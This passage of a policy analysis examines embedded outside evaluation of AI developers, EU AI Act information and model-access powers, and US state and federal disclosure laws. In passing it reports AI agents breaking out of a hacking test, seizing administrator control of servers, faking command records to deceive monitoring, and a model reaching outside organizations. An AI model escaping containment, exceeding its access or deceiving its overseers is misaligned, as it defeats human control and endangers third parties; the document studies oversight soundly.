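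Whether that is consistent with the September promises depends on how one reads them. Amodei promised that evaluators could publish "key findings", and a company can remove evidence without changing the findings. Requiring the company's approval for a whole report is much harder to reconcile with the words "without editorial control", even if the company always approves.

### Anthropic and Accenture

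Anthropic has said more about evaluators' capacity than about their access. The company and Accenture expect to invest billions in embedded evaluation, which could matter a great deal because the existing evaluators are small and the work is slow.

However, an expected investment doesn't entitle an evaluator to information, or determine which records it can open, who approves its report or what happens if Anthropic refuses a request. Transluce answered these questions about its own pilot, and an evaluator working under the Accenture partnership should answer them before anyone relies on its conclusions.

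Accenture's independence is also open to question, because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. The open letter's first condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. If Accenture's own staff carry out the evaluations, the firm would be judging a product it also earns money from selling. Accounting firms faced a similar conflict when they sold consulting services to the companies they audited, and in 2002 Congress barred them from selling many of those services to them. Accenture's conflict is smaller if it only pays for evaluations that others design and conduct.

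Anthropic's dealings with METR are a better guide to its practice so far. The redaction terms for METR's October assessment were close to those Transluce accepted at OpenAI.

### Whether the pilots keep the promise

The main differences between what the companies promised, what the letter's signatories requested and what OpenAI signed are these:

| | September pledges | Open letter | OpenAI's November agreements |
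|---|---|---|---|
| Access | That of an employee | That of senior staff who do comparable work | Selected models and records, with OpenAI deciding on Transluce's further requests |
| Evaluators | Independent outsiders | Several independent organizations | Four organizations that OpenAI chose, with approval of Transluce's individual staff |
| Talking to employees | Implied by employee access | Candid one-on-one conversations | Approved employees for Apollo, which needs attestation or independent proof to publish what they say |
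| Publication | "Without editorial control" (Amodei) or with "editorial independence" (OpenAI) | Findings and evidence, with narrow redactions | Conclusions, with broad redactions of evidence and, for Transluce, nothing on internal-only models |
| Disputes | No procedure | Unfiltered communication with the board | For Transluce, executives and a board committee |
| Can an evaluator enforce it? | No | No | Yes, as far as the signed terms are binding |

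Critics focused on the gap between the table's first and last columns. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which is a serious limitation for anyone studying how a company handles risk.

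Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated that breach. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety, and all three said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back. He has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support his criticism. Transluce agrees that it does not have an employee's access.

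Korbak also objected, only partly correctly, that evaluators who do a specific job can't achieve what auditors with employee-level access could. Apollo Research itself proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute particular safety claims, because this gives readers a definite answer. But the chosen claims may omit important risks. None of the four that Apollo will examine is about how staff respond to an alarm, although on-call staff at OpenAI let a test continue in June after a monitoring tool had flagged it. An evaluator should be able to add a claim when it sees something worrying, as METR can within its training run.

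OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Comparison with earlier practice gives her claim considerable support. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let outsiders test early checkpoints before release, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of scheming, hacking and the ability to plan laboratory work. These tests mainly examined what a model could do.

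Some of what the pilots offer is not new, because METR already had access to internal models and raw chains of thought for its risk report early in 2026. The pilots add weeks or months on site and, at least for Apollo and METR, the chance to examine training while asking follow-up questions. This is more useful for finding out why a model misbehaves than another week with the finished model.

Mowshowitz also notes, in OpenAI's favor, that nobody forced the company to do any of this. If critics attack every voluntary step as severely as they would a refusal, developers may stop taking such steps. But a developer that wins praise for a promise should expect people to remember what it promised.

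Transluce warns that redactions could prevent it from sharing the full evidence for its claims, and that embedded assessments can't replace public transparency and other oversight. Apollo warned in September that embedded evaluation might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight. A favorable report from Transluce would therefore support a conclusion about the released models and selected tests it examined, but it would be poor evidence about OpenAI's unreleased models. Transluce could not publish findings about those models, even if it had tested one and found nothing wrong.

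These warnings are most useful if the evaluators feel free to repeat them in their final reports. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing about OpenAI while hoping to be invited back. METR's investigators admitted that a similar concern had affected their judgment after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could remove much of this pressure by signing the 2027 agreement before it reads the first report.

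## What European Union law lets the Commission demand

OpenAI can refuse if Transluce asks for more material than their agreement provides. The European Commission, however, gained the power on August 2, 2026 to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can now demand information from them and, in some circumstances, access to the models. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles day-to-day enforcement.

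The act calls such a developer a "provider" and requires every provider to document its models. Some models carry "systemic risk", meaning that they are among the most capable and could cause serious harm across the EU. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

### Requests for documents and answers

The European Commission's *Article 91* reproduces the current text of the act, which lets the Commission request the documentation that the act already requires a provider to prepare, such as a description of how it trained and tested the model. The Commission can also request any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance".

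The article applies its necessity test only to information beyond the required documentation. The Commission therefore doesn't have to show why it needs each required document, much as a union in American labor law doesn't have to show why it needs information about its members' pay. It does have to state the purpose of its request.

The requirement that information be "necessary" may differ little in practice from the labor standard, which sounds looser because information only has to be probably useful. EU competition law also limits the Commission to necessary information, and courts have applied that limit by asking whether the Commission could reasonably suppose that the information would help it detect an infringement. If courts read the AI Act the same way, the Commission could request internal test results on hacking without first proving that the developer had hidden any.

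In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. A vague statement of purpose can invalidate the request. In a 2016 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a request to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. An AI developer could rely on that ruling to challenge an equally vague request.

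The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request, but doesn't have to. The developer's lawyers can send the answers, though the developer remains responsible for them.

The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can't demand information from a developer directly, but it can send the Commission a reasoned request. The Commission may then approach the developer if the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work, or it may decline the request.

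Article 91 does not mention interviewing employees or visiting offices, though in competition cases the Commission can inspect a company's premises and ask staff to explain documents. An overseer who wants to know whether a manager understood an alarm will learn less from a written answer prepared by lawyers than from interviewing the manager.

### Access to the model itself

The AI Office can also evaluate a model under the European Commission's *Article 92*, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do so to check whether a provider is following the act, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after the scientific panel sends it a formal alert. It doesn't have to request documents before investigating systemic risks.

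For either purpose, the Commission can request access through an API, the interface that lets a program send inputs to a model, or through other appropriate technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline.

The act doesn't mention weights here, but the Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), do. They list access to the weights and to the computers that run the model, as well as access "to inspect and modify the system state" during use, which presumably covers reading and steering activations. The list doesn't name fine-tuning, the most useful method in the sandbagging experiment, but it is open-ended, so a careful request would include fine-tuning explicitly.

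The Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's employees have. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a month before Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access as an employee. Altman's promise was broader in one respect, because the regulation covers access to the model but not internal messages or conversations with colleagues.

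Unlike Article 91, Article 92 has no general test of necessity, but the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after documents prove insufficient. The regulation also requires any access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" and to reach the parts of the model necessary to achieve them. The AI Office might need only an API to check whether a chatbot refuses to write attack code, but it would have a good case for working with the weights to find out how well the model could hack without its refusals.

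Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft and manipulation. The regulation lets the Commission specify the conditions of access, so it could have its evaluators work on the developer's own machines without receiving a copy of the model.

An evaluator working on those machines ordinarily reveals its questions to the developer. The regulation therefore lets the Commission require the developer to switch off logs that track the evaluation, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The Commission should use this power carefully, because a security team may rely on the same logs to detect a thief.

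The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could count against groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which have some of the most experience because they have worked inside developers.

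A developer can give reasons for objecting to an outside expert, but it can't veto one. By contrast, OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team. The Commission may need outside help. Before the Commission's powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### What happens to the developer's secrets

Neither article lists confidentiality as a reason to refuse. The developer hands over its secrets, and the law restricts what the Commission can do with them. This is almost the reverse of *Detroit Edison*, which let the employer withhold its test from the union.

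The main restriction, Article 78 of the act, requires the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the act to protect trade secrets and source code, among other things. It also requires the authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. A developer could argue that "strictly necessary" is a stricter test than Article 91 seems to set. The EU's founding treaty also requires officials to keep professional secrets, even after they leave their jobs.

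Outside experts accept the same duties. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them, and it can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets. Members of the scientific panel sign confidentiality declarations, according to the Commission's page on the panel.

A developer's secrets could also be exposed if they are in the Commission's file when it opens formal proceedings against another developer. The accused company has a right to see the evidence, but its staff get only a redacted version. A few named outside lawyers and experts can read the full documents, as long as they don't show them to anyone else. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these lawyers and experts.

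In those proceedings, the Commission can require a company to justify its claim of secrecy for each document or part of a document, and to describe what it has redacted. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. As in American labor law, a bare claim of confidentiality isn't enough. A weakness of both sets of rules is that a company's delay could expose someone else's secrets, such as a customer's.

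These protections make it easier to justify a broad power to demand information, but they also mean the public may learn very little of what the Commission finds.

### The code of practice and its outside evaluators

The Commission can use these powers itself or through experts it appoints. The independent evaluators that developers hire rely instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which turns the act's general duties into specific commitments. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

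The code's signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They have to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. Depending on the test, this can include access to the model's internals, permission to fine-tune it, or a version with few safety measures. The code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days.

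A signatory can do without these outside tests in two situations:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process.
- The signatory searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find one. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

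Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could describe a new model as a minor update, or set conditions that no good evaluator would accept.

Signatories also commit to giving some outside evaluators free access to the model after its release to research its risks. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish their findings, and can normally ask them to delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Adding such a limit to the embedded pilots would be useful.

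None of this gives an evaluator a right of its own. The code is voluntary, and signing it is only one way for a developer to show the Commission that it is meeting its duties under the act. Only the Commission can enforce those duties. The code also lets the developer choose its evaluators, so an organization that isn't chosen has no right to replace the one that was.

If a signatory gives an evaluator only five days with a model, the evaluator can't use the code to sue for the other fifteen days. It can report the shortfall to the AI Office, which has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, but the office decides whether to act. An evaluator that wants an enforceable right should have the code's terms written into its contract.

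### Who qualifies, and what embedding should mean

The AI Office is working out who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator. In July it presented a draft scoring system to experts from 19 organizations, and in October it published a report on the discussion, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have experience testing for systemic risks and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants were broadly positive but raised concerns, and the office says its views may change.

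A public score would make the code's second exception harder to abuse, because a developer could hardly say that no suitable evaluator existed if the office had already rated several highly. But giving much weight to track records could shut out new groups, especially if their previous work is confidential.

On November 27, the office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether embedded evaluators should get advance notice of new training methods and access to internal-only models, training data and incident records. It also asks who should resolve disputes about scope, and on what grounds and for how long a developer could redact or delay a report.

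OpenAI's November agreements left many of the same matters largely to OpenAI. The workshop won't bind anyone, but it could have legal effects later. The act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate those models with methods that reflect the state of the art. If experts come to regard embedded evaluation as part of the state of the art, the Commission could argue that a developer without it does not meet this requirement.

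### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in their dealings with the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". He adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to evaluate and secure those models.

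The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports. The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

That figure probably overstates how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links the figure to requests about copyright, which went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name these developers, but told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some companies because it was already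 in close contact with them.

On safety, the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. An evaluator can't force a developer to explain why it refused a request for training records, but the Commission can ask the developer how it treats evaluators and act on the answer.

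OpenAI received particular attention because of the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic because one of its models had gained access to three outside organizations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Without Article 91, the office might have had to rely on what the companies chose to send.

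According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies for more information in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Both companies have replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing their answers on December 6 and, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open that month. The answers are not public, and they are only the companies' own accounts. An open letter that Uuk summarizes argues that the EU needs the capacity to verify such claims, for example about test results and the use of computing power. Article 92 provides the legal means to do so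 for models that the act covers.

### A model that never goes on sale

OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The hardest question about the Commission's powers is whether it can demand information about such a model, or access to it.

The narrow reading starts from the act's definitions. Articles 91 and 92 apply to a model's "provider", defined as someone who develops a model and "places it on the market" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 91*). A company that never sells or otherwise supplies a model doesn't seem to be its provider. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say this puts testing outside the Commission's powers. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the act "product legislation" in an interview for Soares's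 *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). He sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

The Commission reads the act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risk last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Soares also reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software. This suggests the Commission thinks the act covers at least some accidents in testing.

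The law gives some support to the broad reading. Some duties begin before release, since the European Commission's guidance on enforcement explains that a developer has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will be among the most advanced. The act's preamble says that its duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The procedural rules also let the Commission act urgently to keep a model off the market, which would be of limited use if its powers began only after release.

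Most of these arguments don't establish the Commission's authority over a model that the developer doesn't plan to sell, because they also fit one that it does plan to sell. It makes sense to supervise a model of the second kind during training, since the public will soon be using it. The preamble's sentence about systemic risk goes further, but a preamble only helps to interpret a law. Neither a preamble nor procedural rules that the Commission wrote itself can easily override a definition.

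The exemption for research has limits too. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. However, the act uses that phrase for trials that someone deliberately runs outside a laboratory, which doesn't describe an escape well. The exemption is also poorly suited to a model that a company uses every day to write its software, because that is ordinary work, not research. Even if the exemption didn't apply, the Commission would have to show that the company was the model's provider.

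The Commission can often avoid the problem by asking about a model that is on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents in the breach. If OpenAI supplied it in the EU, the Commission could investigate how the company had secured it during the test. Both models' agents used the same message board, so understanding what one model's agents did would probably require the other's records.

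The strength of the Commission's position therefore depends on how the internal model is connected to a released one:

| Model | Information under Article 91 | Access under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| A released model, tested internally with reduced safeguards | Yes | Yes, if either ground applies |
| An unreleased version from the same pretraining run as a released model | Probably | Arguable, if the Commission is right about the lifecycle |
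| A separate internal model that trains or monitors a released one | Yes, where it bears on the released model | Doubtful |
| A research model with no link to any product | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The two powers give different results in the third row because Article 91 covers any information necessary to assess whether the provider is complying, while Article 92 gives access only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A developer would find it hard to withhold a report on how an internal model monitors its chatbot, but would have a much better argument for withholding the internal model's weights.

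The fourth row shows a gap in the act. A company could keep its most capable model to itself, use it to speed up its research and argue that the act doesn't apply. The Commission's power to take a model off the market wouldn't help, because the model would never have been on sale. The Commission can press its broad reading of the act and let the courts decide, which may take years, or ask legislators to extend the definition of a provider to companies that use very capable models internally. Extending the definition is better, because an overseer shouldn't have to wait for an accident involving a released model before it can ask about a company's internal ones.

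## What United States law requires developers to disclose

The AI safety laws that American states have passed so far list the documents a developer must publish or send to the state. Once a developer has supplied them, it generally doesn't have to answer further questions. The European Commission, by contrast, can make a developer answer questions of the Commission's choosing.

If a developer publishes a summary saying that its new model failed to break into a practice network, California is entitled to the summary, but its AI law doesn't entitle a state official who doubts the result to the transcripts behind it. In Hohfeld's terms, the state has a claim to certain documents but no power to create a duty to provide others by asking for them.

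Illinois will go a little further by requiring an outside audit, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further. Until then, officials who want more have to rely on subpoenas and other general powers that are not specific to AI.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its requirements apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

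Under these definitions, a company that trains a large enough model is a "frontier developer" even if it keeps the model to itself, so California avoids the problem that research models pose for EU law. But a company with revenue below the threshold would escape most of the duties, however capable its model was.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

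When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarizes the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model it uses only internally.

The developer must also comply with its own framework, which can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If OpenAI wrote Sam Altman's pledge of employee-like access for evaluators into its framework and then broke it, only California's attorney general could sue, so the evaluators could not enforce the pledge themselves. OpenAI could also withdraw the promise by publishing a new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. The act's penalties for broken promises may lead a cautious developer to make fewer promises.

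The state's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

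Developers can redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. This requirement resembles the one in labor law to show a specific confidentiality interest, but the act doesn't assign anyone to review redactions. Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years, which preserves it for a later investigation.

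The act doesn't require an audit. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped the requirement.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March to align it with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits the audit requirement found in earlier drafts.

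The main difference from California is that New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules and enforce the act. What developers must tell the department may therefore depend on rules it has yet to write.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, according to Levi and colleagues. It too takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to have a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later.

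BillTrack50's summary of *IL SB0315* says the act provides for access as part of the annual audit. The Daily Herald reports that late amendments clarified who can be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. An auditor should therefore be able to see confidential records under conditions of secrecy.

However, only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, so an auditor who can't get a file has to either persuade the attorney general to sue or say in the audit report that the file was missing. An auditor who hopes the developer will hire it again next year has a reason to avoid both.

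The three laws compare as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main public documents | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports |
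| Who receives summaries of internal risks | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |

PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* describes New York's reports as confidential and exempt from public records disclosure. In Illinois, incident reports go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). This gives the attorney general, who enforces the act, an early warning.

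### Why California's reporting duty missed the Hugging Face breach

According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach because the law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. There are four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
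2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. That rules out the first three kinds of incident. A California Assembly analysis shows that the legislature deliberately chose this restriction, because late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm.

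The fourth doesn't require injury, and it is the only one with an exception for evaluations. The exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. OpenAI could argue that it applies because the agents were taking a hacking test, ExploitGym. But ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software, and it was not designed to elicit the faked command records that the agents produced.

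OpenAI is not excused from reporting the breach simply because it began in an evaluation. California would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, not just to get a better score. It would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI has reasonable answers to both, but the case is closer than a quick reading of the act suggests.

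Under a broader definition, the state would have learned of the breach, but not much about its causes. An incident report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services has to review the report, but the act doesn't let it demand the agents' transcripts, which the outside investigators needed to understand what had happened.

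New York's law won't close this gap when it takes effect in January. Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives a definition of a reportable incident very close to California's, including the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, but it doesn't apply to incidents outside that definition.

### Testing by consent in Washington

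Congress hasn't enacted a federal equivalent of these laws. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law about national defense supplies, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The White House accord of September 2026 is only a pledge, so the outside assessors it calls for have no right to any particular record. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and that his administration hasn't said how it will monitor them.

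Earlier that month, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right had asked the White House to release its voluntary framework on AI security (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Outsiders need to be able to read a company's commitments to check whether it is keeping them.

The government's own testing center, in the Commerce Department, also depends on developers' consent. Formerly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has had no permanent leader since a director resigned after a few months.

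In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information also reported that the commerce secretary had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the center.

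According to an Associated Press story on ABC News, some critics worry that the White House might politicize the center's decisions, and that its findings could be altered or toned down to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center would benefit from both, but more money wouldn't let it require a developer to submit a model for testing.

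The stronger reason for concern is that the center has stopped publishing its research. Congress was asking about this in August, before the reported move, so the move can't fully explain it. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test a model and doesn't publish the results gives the public little reason for confidence. Making the center independent of the White House would solve only part of that problem.

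### Subpoenas and other general powers

American officials can demand documents from AI developers under laws that apply to business generally. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can order a company to answer written questions even if the agency doesn't suspect a violation. In September 2025, it used this power to question seven companies, including OpenAI, about chatbots that act as companions.

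The legal standard is nearly as generous as the one for unions. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could investigate a company simply to make sure it was obeying the law, provided the demand was within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and reasonably relevant. An official could therefore demand test results without first proving that the published summary was false.

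The FTC has good grounds to check a developer's claim that its chatbot is safe, since customers may rely on it, but weaker grounds to ask about a research model that no customer uses. Congressional committees can investigate more broadly because they can subpoena documents on almost anything Congress could legislate about, but they are not set up to examine thousands of training records every year.

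General investigative powers can also make a duty to publish more useful. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can subpoena business records in an investigation. If the official who doubted the hacking result persuaded the attorney general to investigate, the state might get the transcripts. This is a slow way to check one test result, and it depends on the attorney general's priorities. An evaluator or university researcher can suggest an investigation but can't open one.

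### What the FRONTIER Act would let evaluators see

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give some outside evaluators a right of access under federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it in July with four other members. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

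The bill would require every "large" developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The requirement would therefore cover some heavily funded companies that earn too little to meet the state thresholds.

"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the government. An auditor might approve a developer that carefully followed a weak framework, but a verifier would have to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models that the developer used only internally.

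Both would be entitled to timely access to records, staff, systems and "all other information reasonably necessary" for their work. In some respects these terms are much better than those OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators in November. For example, the bill does not let the developer limit interviews to approved employees, and verifiers would get unredacted records.

The access clauses don't mention a model's weights, but "systems" and "all other information" are better read as covering them when the evaluator needs them. A developer could argue that Congress would have named weights if it had meant to include them, since another part of the bill, which limits state audits, lists weights, training data and source code. An amendment naming weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning would prevent an expensive dispute.

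Under the bill, a developer could control access to secret information but could not refuse access because the information is secret. It could make auditors read documents on its premises, restrict their notes and copies, and require confidentiality. Its conditions for verifiers would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The auditors' clause has no such limit, so a developer could ban all notes and make a long audit very difficult. Congress should apply the same limit to the conditions for auditors.

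The developer would publish the verifier's report, with redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, privacy or a few similar interests. If an attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 30 days to review it and could read the full report privately. The September open letter on embedded evaluation did not provide for such a review.

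The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could also demand the verifier's unredacted report and its supporting material. After a serious incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to negotiate for records. If agents broke out of a test again, the government could send in a verifier with a legal right to the records.

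The bill would probably have required a report of that breach too. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. OpenAI's staff found on July 4 that agents had gained administrator control of a server. If that counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due around July 7, the day OpenAI resumed the tests.

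Evaluators could not enforce these rights themselves. A verifier could refer a refusal to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had opted in, and any of them could sue. A university laboratory would have a right of access only if a developer hired it as an auditor or a licensed verifier, or if it worked as a verifier's subcontractor.

### What the states would lose

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. His executive order can't repeal state statutes, but Congress can override them by passing a law.

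The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets, so the sponsors evidently want to replace all three, though states could argue that existing laws aren't new.

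The bill's limits on state laws would apply without delay, but the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to set up a system for reporting incidents, and developers would have at least a year before they needed an auditor. For several months, California might be unable to enforce its reporting duty while the federal government had no system to receive the reports. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

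### The case for and against the bill

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a risk-based national framework. The bill would give outsiders much more access than California or New York does, which is a better argument for it than the simplicity of one set of rules for developers. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the three state laws are already similar enough to form a de facto national standard.

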